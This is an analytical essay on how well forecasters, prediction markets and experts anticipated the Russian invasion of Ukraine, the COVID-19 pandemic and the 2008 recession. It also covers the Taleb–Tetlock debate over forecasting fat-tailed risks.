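The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will Russia invade Ukraine by December 31, 2022?* (2021) opened for forecasts on 10 December on a site then called INFER. Its background note summarises what the public knew that day. US intelligence counted 70,000 Russian troops near the border, and Ukrainian officials counted more than 90,000. A US report described Russian plans to invade with 175,000 troops as early as the new year. President Putin wanted a guarantee that NATO would not expand towards Russia, and President Biden had refused to give one. Russian diplomats said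 their country would never invade unless provoked.

Governments don't usually publish this kind of intelligence. In *The Russia-Ukraine War*, a report for the Washington think tank CSIS, Cohen and O'Brien (2024) explain that Western agencies published it partly to deter Russia and partly to strengthen Western resolve. Forecasters therefore had unusually good information, but from a source with an obvious motive to sound alarming.

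The table lists the main public warnings alongside the forecasts. Most of the Metaculus figures come from Metaculus' *Ukraine Conflict* (2022), which gives the community's probability of an invasion in 2022. The Metaculus figures for 31 January and 2 February come from Astral Codex Ten's review of the forecasts, which also includes the figure for Manifold, a new site where people bet play money. Clay Graubard, co-founder of the forecasting site Global Guessing, gave his numbers in a podcast interview with 80,000 Hours (2022).

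| Date | Warnings and Russian moves | Metaculus | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–12 December | US describes plans for 175,000 troops | 35% | |
| About 1 January | Build-up continues | | Graubard 62% |
| 18 January | White House says Russia could attack at any point | 52% | |
| 31 January – 2 February | Talks have produced no deal | 44%, then 49% | Graubard 88% |
| 11–14 February | US tells its citizens to leave within 48 hours | 65% | Graubard over 90%, Manifold 36% |
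| 18–19 February | Biden says he is convinced Putin has decided; US estimates up to 190,000 troops | 75% | |
| 20–22 February | Putin orders "peacekeepers" into the Donbas | 89% | Graubard 99% |
| 23 February | Eve of the invasion | | Insight Prediction 78% |

Metaculus describes its forecast as rising steadily, but the late January readings suggest a dip of about eight points. Graubard's forecast also fell during January. American and Russian officials were holding serious talks about European security, and France and Germany were trying to revive an agreement on the Donbas, the region of eastern Ukraine that Russian-backed separatists partly controlled. By February he thought those efforts had failed.

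A move from 35% to 89% multiplies the odds by 15, so the crowd treated the evidence from those ten weeks as about 15 times as likely if Russia was going to invade as if it wasn't. That is a large shift, but smaller than one might expect from nearly 200,000 troops and a US president announcing that Russia had decided to invade. The troop buildup was hard to interpret because a good bluff also needs troops, and Russia had massed them near Ukraine in the spring of 2021 without invading.

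The more informative signs were preparations that Russia could have skipped if it were bluffing. Robert de Neufville, a superforecaster interviewed alongside Graubard, mentioned blood supplies and changes to the rules on conscripts. He had not been following the crisis closely in January. When asked on his own podcast whether Russia would invade, he had said, in effect, that an invasion made no sense and so probably wouldn't happen. He later called this mirror imaging, the mistake of assuming that other people see a situation as you do.

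Graubard had more time. His first forecast took hours, and towards the end he was working on the question eight or nine hours a day. He had a theory of what each side wanted and what would satisfy it, so he could track whether the peaceful options were running out instead of waiting for proof that Putin wasn't bluffing. He wondered afterwards whether it was worth 40 hours to go from 96% to 99%, which improved his Brier score by 0.0015.

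### Who was late

Manifold, which had only just started and had few users, was at 36% on 14 February and barely reached 50% before the invasion. The real-money markets were small too. *Forecasting Newsletter* (2022) names two, Insight Prediction and Futuur. *Interlude*, a note in another newsletter that February, advised readers to use discretion with both because one was new and the other had few users. Private bettors wagered more, and paid out at least $444,000 on the invasion.

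Insight's market handled nearly $400,000, yet its price implied only a 78% chance of an invasion on the evening before it began. Insight's founder, Douglas Campbell, apologised for this. A single trader had bought the vast majority of the "no" shares, and nobody with enough money bet against him. A "yes" share bought at 78 cents returned 28% within days, a large reward for anyone who believed the public warnings. Campbell was among those who didn't buy until the outcome was obvious.

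Many Ukrainians did not believe Russia would invade, even though they had the most at stake. President Zelensky reassured the public until almost the last day. *Predicting a global catastrophe*, a forum post about the lessons of the war, cites a poll taken three days before the invasion in which only 35% of Ukrainians expected one.

The platforms asked different questions, so these results are a poor basis for ranking them. INFER's question required at least 50,000 Russian troops to enter Ukraine, counting the separatist areas but not Crimea, by the end of the year. A 2021 question on Good Judgment Open asked whether NATO or a NATO member would accuse Russia of invading between 30 December 2021 and 31 May 2022, with separate answers for an attack on the Donbas alone and one that went further. A few thousand Russian soldiers entering the Donbas could have settled the Good Judgment Open question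 without meeting INFER's threshold.

The archived forecasts can also mislead. The final forecasts shown on INFER's page (89%) and Good Judgment Open's (100%) date from after the invasion began, so they are no evidence of foresight. Astral Codex Ten relied on a chart by Graubard to compare the platforms in the weeks before the invasion. Good Judgment's superforecasters reacted most sharply to news, INFER's forecast rose gradually whatever happened, and Metaculus looked best. The blog's author couldn't tell how much of Metaculus's lead was due to question wording.

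Even if the questions had been identical, one invasion would be only weak evidence about which of these forecasters is better. In mid-February, Metaculus gave 65% and Manifold 36%, so the invasion would shift the odds toward Metaculus by a factor of only 1.8. The final figures were 89% for Metaculus and 78% for Insight, which gives a factor of 1.14. De Neufville accepted that Graubard had been much more right than he was, but still worried about anyone going as high as 99%, because there are always possibilities nobody has thought of.

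### Why most experts said no

Most experts who published forecasts did worse than any of these platforms. *Utility-based predictions of military escalation*, a journal article, surveys English-language forecasts by scholars, think-tank analysts and specialists on Russia from late 2021 until the invasion. The overwhelming majority thought a full-scale attack unlikely, most of them because it would do Russia too much harm. They expected an invasion to lead to a long war, a hostile occupation, severe sanctions and perhaps a threat to Putin's own hold on power. A report for the Institute for the Study of War went through the likely damage to Russia and concluded that Putin was "very unlikely to launch an invasion".

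The experts were right that invading would do Russia enormous harm, and Russia's leaders had plenty of information suggesting that it would. According to the article, the experts misjudged how willing the Russian government had become to take risks, a willingness that had grown steadily from Georgia in 2008 to Crimea in 2014 and beyond. They also misjudged how overconfident the government was in its own assumptions, partly because officials had learned to tell their superiors what they wanted to hear. Russia left large reserves in Western institutions, where other governments promptly froze them, which is hard to explain if anyone in Moscow had expected the full sanctions.

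There were signs of both before 2022, but they were ambiguous. An assassination abroad, for example, can look either reckless or coldly calculated. Analysts had much more evidence that Russia's rulers cared about money and survival, so they relied on that. The article admits that its writers had also thought a full invasion unlikely, for much the same reason.

I find this more convincing as an account of how the experts reasoned than as a guide to the next crisis. Weighing costs and benefits gives the right answer most of the time, because most governments in most years don't start large wars. A forecaster who dropped the method after Ukraine would issue many false alarms. A better lesson is to put a number on "unlikely", which few of the published forecasts did, and keep revising it. An analyst who judged the invasion improbable in December could have reached 80% by mid-February without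 giving up the theory, provided they also asked what they would expect to see if Putin disagreed with them about the costs.

A base rate would have helped, though it is not obvious which one. De Neufville wished he had consulted the databases of past wars. Graubard started from Russia's record of going back into Ukraine, then relied more and more on the details of the case. He also noted that the two decades after the Cold War, when the United States had no serious rival, may be a poor guide to how often countries invade each other now. The rate of invasion is tiny across all pairs of countries in all years and far higher among countries that have already seized part of a neighbour and are massing troops on its border, but there are so few cases of the second kind that their rate is largely guesswork.

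### Right about the invasion, wrong about the war

Metaculus users had successfully forecast the invasion, but they then overestimated Russia's chance of taking Kyiv. On the first day of the war, they gave the city up to a 90% chance of falling by 1 April. Within days, as people saw how hard Ukraine was fighting, the forecast dropped to 69%. It was 14% by 14 March and 2% a week later. Kyiv did not fall, so the 90% forecast has a Brier score of 0.81, about twice as bad as the score for their 35% forecast of an invasion in December.

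Leading military experts also misjudged the two armies badly, and with great confidence. Introducing Cohen and O'Brien's report, CSIS wrote that the attack was foreseen, "but the immediate outcomes were astonishing". De Neufville had thought the Russian army a little overrated, but he didn't know enough to challenge the specialists and mostly accepted their view.

Astral Codex Ten noted that commentators tended to be right about either whether Russia would invade or how the war would go, but not both. The political writer Richard Hanania put the chance of invasion at 65% on 2 February, when Metaculus was at 49%, and at 95% by the eve of the war, but he also predicted that Ukrainians would not mount an insurgency. The strategist Edward Luttwak correctly insisted that Russia had too few troops to conquer Ukraine, an unusual view at the time, but he concluded that Putin was too sensible to try.

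Both mistakes come from assuming that Putin had judged the military balance correctly. If he had, he would have invaded only if the war would be easy. He invaded and the war was hard, so he must have misjudged the balance. Forecasters could have allowed for that by estimating the chance of an invasion and the chance of its success separately, but according to the 80,000 Hours interview, the chance of success got little attention until a week or two before the war.

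### The questions nobody asked

Russian troops were already front-page news when Good Judgment Open and INFER opened their questions in December 2021. Forecasters on both platforms had to judge a danger that others had already identified, which is a useful skill but a different one from spotting the danger themselves.

Before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, forecasters had neither months of published satellite images nor a president announcing that an attack was coming. Gunmen from Gaza killed about 1,200 people in Israel in a day. It is not clear that any public platform had a question open that would have covered a raid on that scale. However, The New York Times reported that November that Israeli officials had obtained a Hamas plan for such an attack more than a year earlier and had judged it too ambitious for the group to carry out.

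On paper, a platform that gave Ukraine 35% in December 2021 looks worse than one that had never considered Gaza at all.

Broad questions are more likely to cover surprises than additional questions about particular ones, which the question writer has to imagine first. Someone could write "Will more than 500 people die in fighting between Israel and armed groups in Gaza this year?" without thinking of paragliders or a breached fence. Similarly, the 1997 study asked the same people the same question about 40 borders, including many where nothing was going on.

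### Relapses and first outbreaks

Statistical models of conflict take this idea furthest. They estimate the risk of conflict for every country every month, so no country is left out because nobody thought of it. But past violence is the best predictor of future violence, so a model can get high overall scores largely by naming the countries that have just been at war.

The economists Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh call the remaining cases the hard problem. In *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention* (2022), they fed the topics of more than four million newspaper articles into a machine-learning model to test whether it could predict outbreaks in countries with no recent fighting. Shifts in the mix of topics gave some warning, but first outbreaks remained much harder to predict than relapses.

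Part of the reason is that the same forecasting skill produces a larger share of false alarms when events are rarer. The superforecaster described earlier catches half of all events and raises false alarms in 16% of the cases where nothing happens. Suppose, for illustration, that one in five countries just out of a war relapses within a year, and that one in a hundred long-peaceful countries has a first outbreak. This forecaster's warnings would come true 44% of the time in the first group and 3% of the time in the second. In practice, skill will also be lower in the second group, because a model has less information to use when a country has no past violence.

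Ukraine and Israel were both outside the peaceful group, since fighting in the Donbas had gone on since 2014 and Israel and Hamas had fought several wars since 2008. A model that relied on past violence would have rated both countries as dangerous for years. The hard part was predicting that February 2022 and October 2023 would be so much worse than the months before, and a country's history of violence is little help with that.

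## COVID-19 and the dispute over forecasting extreme risks

When COVID-19 appeared in Wuhan, forecasters were dealing with a familiar kind of danger. Specialists had expected a pandemic for decades without knowing when or where it would begin. Tetlock and colleagues note that microbiology textbooks had warned of such a catastrophe twenty years earlier. They call COVID-19 a "grayish" swan, after "black swan," Nassim Taleb's term for a shock that almost nobody saw coming.

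Most forecasters badly underestimated COVID-19. The pandemic also revived an argument between Nassim Taleb and Philip Tetlock over whether forecasters should be asked for probabilities at all when a few rare disasters cause most of the harm.

### January to March 2020

Metaculus opened the question *How many human infections of the 2019 novel coronavirus (2019-nCoV)* on 19 January 2020. It covered infections before 2021, and its range stopped at 100,000. When it closed three weeks later, users put a 79% chance on more than 100,000 infections, but they could not specify how many more.

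On 27 January, Metaculus opened a question about deaths, *How many people will die as a result of the 2019 novel* (2020), and another about infections with a range up to a billion, *How many infections of COVID-19 will be estimated to have occurred* (2020). Comments on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Concerning the recent Wuhan coronavirus outbreak* include some of the early forecasts of deaths.

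Superforecasters forecast how many COVID-19 cases the World Health Organization (WHO) would have reported by 20 March. The question also ran on the public site Good Judgment Open, as *How many total cases of Wuhan coronavirus (2019-nCoV) will have been reported* (2020). The superforecasters' February forecast comes from Slate Star Codex's blog post *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* (2020), and their March forecast from Eurasia Group's *Superforecaster Fridays* (2020). The table also includes a survey of disease modellers from McAndrew and Reich's *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* (2022), and expert forecasts that the magazine UnHerd reported.

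| Date (2020) | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Late January | Metaculus median: 3,500 deaths before 2021 | 5.08 million |
| Early February | Metaculus median: 10,000 deaths before 2021 | 5.08 million |
| 20 February | Superforecasters: 3% chance of over 200,000 reported cases by 20 March | Happened |
| 13 March | Superforecasters: 13% chance of the same | Happened |
| 16 March | Modellers: 45% chance of over 250,000 US deaths in 2020 | 336,802 |
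| 16–17 March | Experts' average: 20,000 US cases by 29 March | 122,653 |
| 28 March | Metaculus median: 331 million infections before 2021 | Over 1 billion |

The 5.08 million figure is an estimate, and governments had confirmed only about 1.8 million deaths by the end of the year. The early February median was too low by a factor of 180 even when compared with the confirmed number. One person on the forum had offered to bet $100 at even odds that confirmed deaths would not pass 10,000. A friend accepted on 30 January, and within about a week the bettor thought they would probably lose.

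The superforecasters saw no reason to revise their 3% forecast in the two weeks after 20 February, according to the Winton Centre's *It's the ignorance, stupid*. By 12 March, the day before they raised it to 13%, the WHO had counted 125,288 cases, about 7,000 (6%) more than the day before. Another 7,000 cases a day would have brought the total to about 181,000 by 20 March, while growth of 6% a day would have brought it to just under 200,000. But China had most of the cases and had nearly stopped its outbreak, so cases elsewhere were growing much faster than 6% a day. Even given the information available at the time, 13% looks too low.

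The total passed 200,000 on 19 March. Law (2020), in the *Time* article *'Superforecasters' Are Making Eerily Accurate Predictions About COVID-19*, still counted the superforecasters' favoured answer of 100,000 to 200,000 as a success because it was only a day out. That reasonably describes how close the forecast was. On the question as written, however, the superforecasters had given the right answer a 3% chance a month earlier, for a Brier score of 0.94.

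A correct answer could be just as uninformative. Good Judgment Open's *How many fatalities caused by the Wuhan coronavirus (COVID-19)* (2020) opened on 21 February with a top bracket of "More than 5,500" deaths by 1 June. The count passed that level on 15 March and was in the hundreds of thousands by June. Someone who had put 100% on the top bracket from the first day would have had a perfect score, but their forecast would not have helped a hospital decide whether to prepare for 6,000 deaths or 6 million.

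The modellers' early forecasts were also too low. In their first four weekly surveys, their median forecast of US cases for the end of the week was on average 51% below the actual number, though later forecasts were about right. But they gave wide ranges that reflected their uncertainty. As of 16 March, their 90% range for US deaths in 2020 ran from 6,000 to more than half a million, and their ranges for weekly cases contained the actual number all thirteen times.

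Forecasters did better at judging how bad the pandemic would be if it spread widely. Metaculus' *If the total estimated number of novel coronavirus cases before 2021 exceeds* (2020) asked how many people would die if infections passed 100 million. The final median forecast was 2.9 million deaths, and the middle half of the distribution ran from 1.1 to 7.7 million. The answer was 5.7 million. But forecasters could revise their predictions until 1 May, by which time they knew far more about the disease.

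### Taleb's case against yes-or-no forecasts

*On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo, 2020) was mainly a reply to the epidemiologist John Ioannidis, who had complained that governments were making decisions without reliable data. The paper also criticized forecasting tournaments, in which people predict whether a number will pass some threshold, because the damage depends on how far past it the number goes.

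Taleb (2020), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, describes a trader who expects the market to rise but bets that it will fall. The trader may be right. Suppose the market has a 70% chance of rising by 1% and a 30% chance of falling by 10%. A rise is the better forecast, but the average change is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.3%, so betting on a rise loses money on average.

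The same gap exists between the probability of a disaster and its expected harm. Let *X* be the harm an event does and *K* a threshold. Forecasters in a tournament estimate the probability that *X* exceeds *K*. A government also needs the expected harm from events above *K*, which is that probability multiplied by the average harm of those events. If the distribution has thin tails, like the normal distribution, most events that exceed a very high threshold do so by a small proportion, so the probability is a good guide to the expected harm. If the tails are fat, events can exceed the threshold by a large proportion, so the probability isn't a good guide.

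Consider a Pareto distribution, a standard model of fat tails, with a minimum of 1. The chance of exceeding *K* is *K*^(−α), where α is the tail exponent and a smaller α means a fatter tail. If α is above 1, the expected harm beyond *K* is

α/(α − 1) × *K*^(1−α).

For a threshold of 100, this gives:

| Tail exponent α | Chance of exceeding 100 | Average size of events above 100 | Expected harm beyond 100 |
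|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.40% | 600 | 2.39 |
| 1.1 | 0.63% | 1,100 | 6.94 |
| 1.01 | 0.95% | 10,100 | 96.5 |

Lowering α from 1.2 to 1.1 multiplies the chance of exceeding 100 by 1.6 and the expected harm beyond 100 by 2.9. From the first row to the last, the chance increases 2.4-fold and the harm 40-fold. At α = 1, the chance is only 1%, but the expected harm is infinite.

These differences would barely show up in forecasters' scores. If the true chance is 0.63%, a forecaster who says 0.40% would have an expected Brier score only slightly worse than one who says 0.63%. It would take about 18,000 independent questions for that expected gap to reach statistical significance.

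Pandemic deaths appear to have a heavier tail than any row of the table. Cirillo and Taleb studied 72 pandemics that each killed more than 1,000 people, and estimated a tail exponent below 1. With an exponent that low, the theoretical average is infinite, so the sample average never settles, and each new record-breaking pandemic can push it far above its old level. The real average must be finite, because deaths can't exceed the world's population. But it depends mainly on pandemics larger than any on record, so knowing the limit is little help in estimating it.

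Taleb and colleagues trace the fat tail to exponential growth. One case becomes about 33,000 in sixty days if cases double every four days, but more than a million if they double every three. Suppose an outbreak grows by a factor of e^*r*, and *r* follows an exponential distribution with rate λ. The chance that the outbreak grows by more than a factor of *x* is the chance that *r* exceeds ln *x*, which is e^(−λ ln *x*) = *x*^(−λ). This is a Pareto distribution with tail exponent λ, so ordinary uncertainty about the growth rate produces a fat tail in the number of victims.

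The early Metaculus forecasts illustrate the problem well. In late January, when the median forecast was 3,500 deaths, users also put a 2% to 3% chance on more than 100 million. Taken literally, even 2% implies at least two million expected deaths, nearly 600 times the median. Anyone who looked only at the median would have seen a minor outbreak. (Few users can have thought hard about whether the chance was 2% or 0.2%, so the two million is only as good as that guess.)

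Taleb and colleagues concluded that governments should act before they have good data, while an outbreak is still small and cheap to stop. They favoured quarantining travellers from far away, preventing super-spreader events and wearing masks. They recommended acting this early only against dangers that multiply and threaten whole societies. Ioannidis had compared the risk of dying from the virus with the risk of driving, but car crashes don't multiply as infections do, so his comparison left out what made the virus dangerous.

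### The reply from Tetlock, Lu and Mellers

Tetlock and colleagues replied in 2022 that forecasting tournaments were meant to improve answers to questions that would resolve soon, not to predict extreme risks. They argued that dismissing this work is like dismissing scientists who improve people's eyesight by 30% because nobody can yet see predators miles away. They agreed that extreme risks call for other methods, such as asking forecasters for full probability distributions and using the log score. They also acknowledged that nobody knows how quickly the gains from superforecasting shrink as events get rarer.

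The reply illustrated the tradeoff between missed disasters and false alarms with two hypothetical curves. Both are based on the assumption that forecasters see a noisy signal that tends to be stronger when an event is coming. The average signal is assumed to be one standard deviation stronger before an event than otherwise for superforecasters, and half a standard deviation stronger for other forecasters. Anyone can catch more events by issuing warnings on weaker signals, but this also produces more false alarms. The first three columns below come from the reply, and the last two apply its rates to events with a 1% base rate.

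| Events caught | False alarm rate, superforecasters | False alarm rate, others | Warnings that come true, superforecasters | Warnings that come true, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 31% | 3.1% | 1.6% |
| 84% | 50% | 67% | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| 99% | 90% | 96% | 1.1% | 1.0% |

Better forecasters give a government a better set of options, but which row it should choose depends on how the harm from a false alarm compares with the harm from a missed disaster. Warnings that are right 3% of the time are worth acting on if the response, when a warning is right, prevents more than about 33 times as much harm as it causes. In the bottom row, it would have to prevent more than about 90 times as much. Those warnings contain almost no information, because a government that acted on them would be responding nearly all the time.

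Taleb in effect chooses a row near the bottom for one class of dangers. Tetlock and colleagues object that someone must still decide which dangers belong to that class. If a frightening enough story is sufficient, anyone who can tell one could veto genetically modified crops or the Large Hadron Collider. Taleb himself accepted in his paper that some risk claims are "frivolous", but calling a claim frivolous largely means judging it very improbable. On this view, precaution relies on probabilities that nobody has written down or checked.

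An April 2020 post on Slate Star Codex argued that the scale of the pandemic was really hard to predict in mid-February, and that the failure to act was worse, because even a 10% chance of a global disaster would have justified tough measures. It praised the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, who urged people to prepare in February 2020. She had also raised the alarm about Ebola in 2014, citing an official projection of up to a million cases, but there were about 30,000. The blog's author did not hold this against her, since her point had been that the outbreak might become that bad.

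### The 2023 rejoinder

In *The Probability Conflation*, Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023) denied that the two approaches complement each other. Their main claim is that being good at predicting the chance of passing a threshold provides "no information" about the harm beyond it. Taleb and Tetlock had written a paper together in 2013, and the two sides now disagree about whether it said the approaches are complementary.

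The probability and the harm can move in opposite directions. Suppose one disease has a 1% chance of killing more than a million people and would kill two million on average if it did. Another has a 0.5% chance of killing more than a million but would then kill twenty million on average. The second is half as likely to pass a million deaths, but the expected deaths from outcomes above that threshold are 100,000, compared with 20,000 for the first.

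The rejoinder also included a new result about inferring an event's size from its probability. In a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1 and a tail exponent of 0.5, an event has a 1% chance of exceeding a size of 10,000 and a 0.5% chance of exceeding 40,000. Estimating the probability as 0.5% instead of 1% therefore quadruples the implied size. Taleb and his co-authors proved that if a forecaster's uncertainty about the probability follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, the average implied size can be infinite.

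This result is a weaker objection to tournaments than it may seem. The size is infinite on average only if the forecaster gives enough weight to probabilities very close to zero. In the example, it is infinite for a forecaster who considers every probability from 0 to 1 equally likely, but finite for one who has better grounds for ruling out the lowest values. More importantly, tournament organisers choose the threshold, such as 200,000 cases, and ask forecasters for the probability, so an error in the answer can't turn into an infinite error in the threshold.

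Taleb and his co-authors ended their rejoinder by asking whether it would help anyone to refine the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17%, and why superforecasters aren't rich if they are so good. The first question is fair, and Tetlock and his colleagues had chosen a much easier case for themselves, a president whose estimate of the chance of a pandemic in 2020 rises from 1% to 10%. The second is hard to reconcile with the rest of the rejoinder. Tetlock's side had asked Taleb for the results of his own strategy for profiting from market crashes, and he and his co-authors answered that a single track record doesn't prove anything general.

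### Where the two sides conflict

Much of the dispute is about two different quantities, an event's probability and its severity. Taleb is right that a yes-or-no forecast leaves out how bad an event will be, and Tetlock never claimed otherwise. But the claim that such a forecast provides "no information" is too strong. Expected harm is probability times average severity, so if severity stays the same, raising the probability from 1% to 10% raises expected harm tenfold. In February 2020, a good estimate of the chance that the virus would escape containment was useful even to someone with only a vague idea of how many people it would kill.

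Taleb's complaint also applies more to the format of the questions than to crowd forecasting, because Metaculus users had been giving a full distribution of deaths since January. His doubts about how far to trust the extreme end of such a distribution are harder to answer, because no proper score can reliably detect errors there and the checks for tail calibration need many extreme outcomes.

His preferred method, extreme value theory, estimates the shape of the tail from the largest events on record, so it is limited to the same few disasters. With 72 pandemics, the standard error of the tail exponent is at least 12% of its value. That may be precise enough to show that the exponent is well below 1, but not to distinguish 1.1 from 1.2, a difference that nearly triples the harm in the Pareto example.

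The method also gives much the same answer every year. A government can use the history of pandemics to decide how much to spend on the stockpiles, laboratories and border checks it needs before an outbreak, but not to decide whether a current outbreak justifies closing schools. That decision requires a judgement about the particular case, and a tournament at least measures the accuracy of such judgements. Even a small probability is enough to justify cheap measures, so the two approaches would probably have led to the same advice on masks and travellers' quarantine in February 2020.

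The underlying dispute is over whether anyone can improve estimates of the probability of very rare events, and COVID-19 provides little evidence either way. The superforecasters' 3% forecast was badly wrong, but it was on only one question. Good Judgment's *COVID-19* (2022), the company's review of its own work, reports exceptional accuracy on nine questions about the return of sports, travel, entertainment and schools. Those questions were about how people would respond to a pandemic already under way, which is much closer to what the tournaments had tested. In their 2022 reply, Tetlock and colleagues announced studies of how well superforecasters and specialists judge threats to humanity's survival, and invited extreme value theorists to take part.

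## The 2008 financial crisis and the record on recessions and crashes

Economists publish growth forecasts for dozens of countries every month, so the record on recessions is long enough to count hits and misses, unlike the record on pandemics or major wars. Financial markets provide another kind of evidence, because investors buy insurance against crashes every day and its price implies a probability. The growth forecasts and the insurance prices have tended to be wrong in opposite directions.

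### Forecasts for 2008 and 2009

American house prices started falling in 2006, losses on mortgages spread through the banks, and the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy in September 2008. By then the United States had been in recession for nine months.

In October 2007, two months before the recession began, economists at the New York branch of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, expected the economy to grow by 2.6% during 2008. It shrank by 3.3%. In *The Failure to Forecast the Great Recession*, a review of the branch's record, Potter (2011) used the size of forecasters' errors between 1986 and 2006 to calculate that growth should have had a 70% chance of landing between 1.3% and 3.9%.

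Judging the forecasters by the 3.3% figure is a little unfair, since the first official estimates showed only a mild decline. Unemployment is a fairer test because statisticians hardly revise it, but the staff did no better there. Their April 2008 forecast of unemployment at the end of 2009 was too low by 4.4 percentage points, or more than six million people. Past errors suggested a 70% chance that the forecast would be within 0.7 points of the actual rate. If forecast errors followed a normal distribution, the chance of a 4.4-point miss would be about one in a billion.

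More plausibly, the range was too narrow. It was based on the years from 1986 to 2006, which included only two American recessions, both mild, so it didn't cover a severe one.

Until the autumn of 2008, the New York staff also put the chance of a recession as bad as the one already under way at no more than 15%. Robert Barro, a Harvard economist on the branch's advisory panel, pointed out that American share prices had fallen about as far as share prices in countries that suffered depressions. Allowing for this raised the estimate to about 50%.

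Private forecasters changed their minds just as late. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia polls about 50 economists each quarter for its Survey of Professional Forecasters. The figures below come from Derby's *Philadelphia Fed Survey Predicts No Recession*; a 2008 blog post, *Philadelphia Fed Forecast*; The Bond Buyer's *Professional Forecasters See 14-Month Recession*; and the Philadelphia Fed's *Pessimism About Near-Term Growth Amid Deteriorating Conditions in the Labor Market*. Quarterly figures are annual rates.

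| Survey | Forecast for the US economy |
|---|---|
| Early 2008 | No recession |
| Spring 2008 | Growth of 1.5% in 2008 and 2.2% in 2009 |
| August 2008 | Growth of 0.7% in the fourth quarter and 1.6% in the first quarter of 2009 |
| November 2008 | Declines of 2.9% and 1.1% in the same two quarters |
| Early 2009 | A decline of 5.2% in the first quarter and 2.0% in 2009 as a whole |

The economy shrank by 2.8% in 2009.

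In the August 2008 survey, the economists also gave a 47% chance that the economy would shrink in the fourth quarter, up from 30% in the previous survey. Someone who read only their forecast of 0.7% growth would not have known that they considered a contraction almost as likely as growth.

Even after Lehman failed, most forecasts fell in steps. CFO reported that a panel of business economists cut its forecast for 2009 growth from 2.2% to 0.7% in a single month, but 0.7% was still far too high. On 9 December, nearly three months after the bankruptcy, the 36 participants in another survey, the Philadelphia Fed's *Forecasters Predict Economic Contraction Through Middle of 2009* (2008), expected the economy to shrink at an annual rate of only 0.9% in the first half of 2009.

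Federal Reserve policymakers were also slow to revise their forecasts. They kept forecasting growth for 2008 as the crisis unfolded and did not lower their 2009 forecasts until that year had begun, according to an analysis by Lansing and Pyle that Financial Advisor reproduced.

### Five recessions out of 153

This forecasting record was typical. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) compares private and official growth forecasts with outcomes in 63 countries between 1992 and 2014. It counts any year in which a country's output fell as a recession, which gives 153 recessions, or 12% of the country-years in the data. The private forecasts are averages across many economists. The official forecasts come from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which publishes them every April and October.

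| Forecast made in | Recessions foreseen, private / IMF | False alarms, private / IMF | Private forecasts too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 / 6 | 8 / 14 | 5.9 points |
| October of the year before | 14 / 17 | 18 / 11 | 4.8 points |
| April of the recession year | 84 / 81 | 27 / 24 | 2.0 points |
| October of the recession year | 118 / 113 | 33 / 27 | 0.4 points |

Before 2008, neither the IMF nor private forecasters foresaw any of the 70 recessions by the previous April. All the successes in the first row came between 2008 and 2014, when the IMF foresaw 6 of 83 recessions and private forecasters foresaw 5.

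Recession forecasts have the same problem that critics found in Finley's tornado forecasts, which were right less often than predicting no tornado every time would have been. Private forecasters' April predictions of whether output would fall the following year were right in 1,150 of 1,306 cases. Predicting growth every time would have been right in 1,153.

The 153 recessions are not independent. Output fell in 40 of the 63 countries in 2009, so missing all 40 is closer to a single mistake than to 40 separate ones. But the earlier misses were spread over more than a decade and several continents, so the overall pattern doesn't depend on the financial crisis.

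Andrew Brigden, an economist at Fathom Consulting, found an even worse record in a larger set of countries. Of 469 downturns since 1988, the IMF had predicted only four by the previous spring, in Equatorial Guinea, Papua New Guinea and Nauru (BNN Bloomberg, 2019). An and colleagues' data include none of those three countries, but they count six successful IMF predictions elsewhere. The two counts must use different definitions of a downturn or a forecast, but both show that the IMF predicted very few downturns.

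### What an average can hide

Judging economists by how often they forecast negative growth makes them look worse at anticipating recessions than they are. A growth forecast is usually roughly an average of the possible outcomes, and that average can be positive even when the risk of recession is high.

In the advanced economies that An and colleagues studied, forecasts a year ahead averaged about 3%, and output fell by about 2% in a typical recession. Suppose next year will bring one of those two results, and let *p* be the chance of a recession. The average forecast is

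3(1 − *p*) − 2*p* = 3 − 5*p*,

which is below zero only if *p* is above 60%. A forecaster who saw a 40% chance of recession, more than three times the usual rate, would still publish growth of 1%, and the table would count it as a miss.

This excuses some of the later misses but not the earliest ones. In April of the year before, economists' forecasts for recession years were nearly the same as for other years, which suggests they had not yet seen trouble coming. By October, forecasts for advanced economies heading into recession had fallen by about 0.9 points. In the two-outcome example, a cut of that size corresponds to raising the chance of recession by 18 percentage points, which is a serious warning even if the published forecast still looks healthy.

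### Why forecasters miss recessions

Forecasters may have too little information to predict recessions. Official statistics arrive late, models tend to pull every forecast towards normal growth, and some recessions follow shocks that are themselves hard to predict. An and colleagues tested the last explanation by leaving out recessions that followed a currency or debt crisis, but forecasts of the remaining recessions were about as bad.

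It is harder to argue that 2008 came without warning. In *Models only get you so far*, a later speech, Potter said that forecasters had numerous signals before the crisis. According to his 2011 review, his colleagues played down the risk of a large fall in house prices because they found no convincing evidence that houses were overpriced. They also paid little attention to the rapid growth of new kinds of mortgage lending, partly because they assumed that markets were pricing the risks correctly. From mid-2007 they understood that a financial crisis was possible, but they did not work out until 2008 how badly one could damage jobs and output. Potter thinks they should have taken a possible fall in house prices seriously even when the evidence was far from convincing.

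Forecasters may also react too slowly to the information they have. The economist William Nordhaus proposed a test for this in 1987. If a forecast already reflects everything known, its past revisions should not help predict the next one. An and colleagues found that past revisions do help. When private forecasters cut a country's growth forecast by one percentage point between October and April, they typically cut it by another 0.35 points by the following October. The IMF typically cut its own forecasts by another 0.21 points.

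Slow updating is a less convincing explanation for forecast errors in recessions. In recession years the 0.35 drops to about 0.09, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. However, the calculation also includes a separate term for recession years, which absorbs a further fall of about 1.6 points. If forecasters kept cutting their forecasts by too little all year, that term would capture part of the effect, so the test doesn't rule out slow updating.

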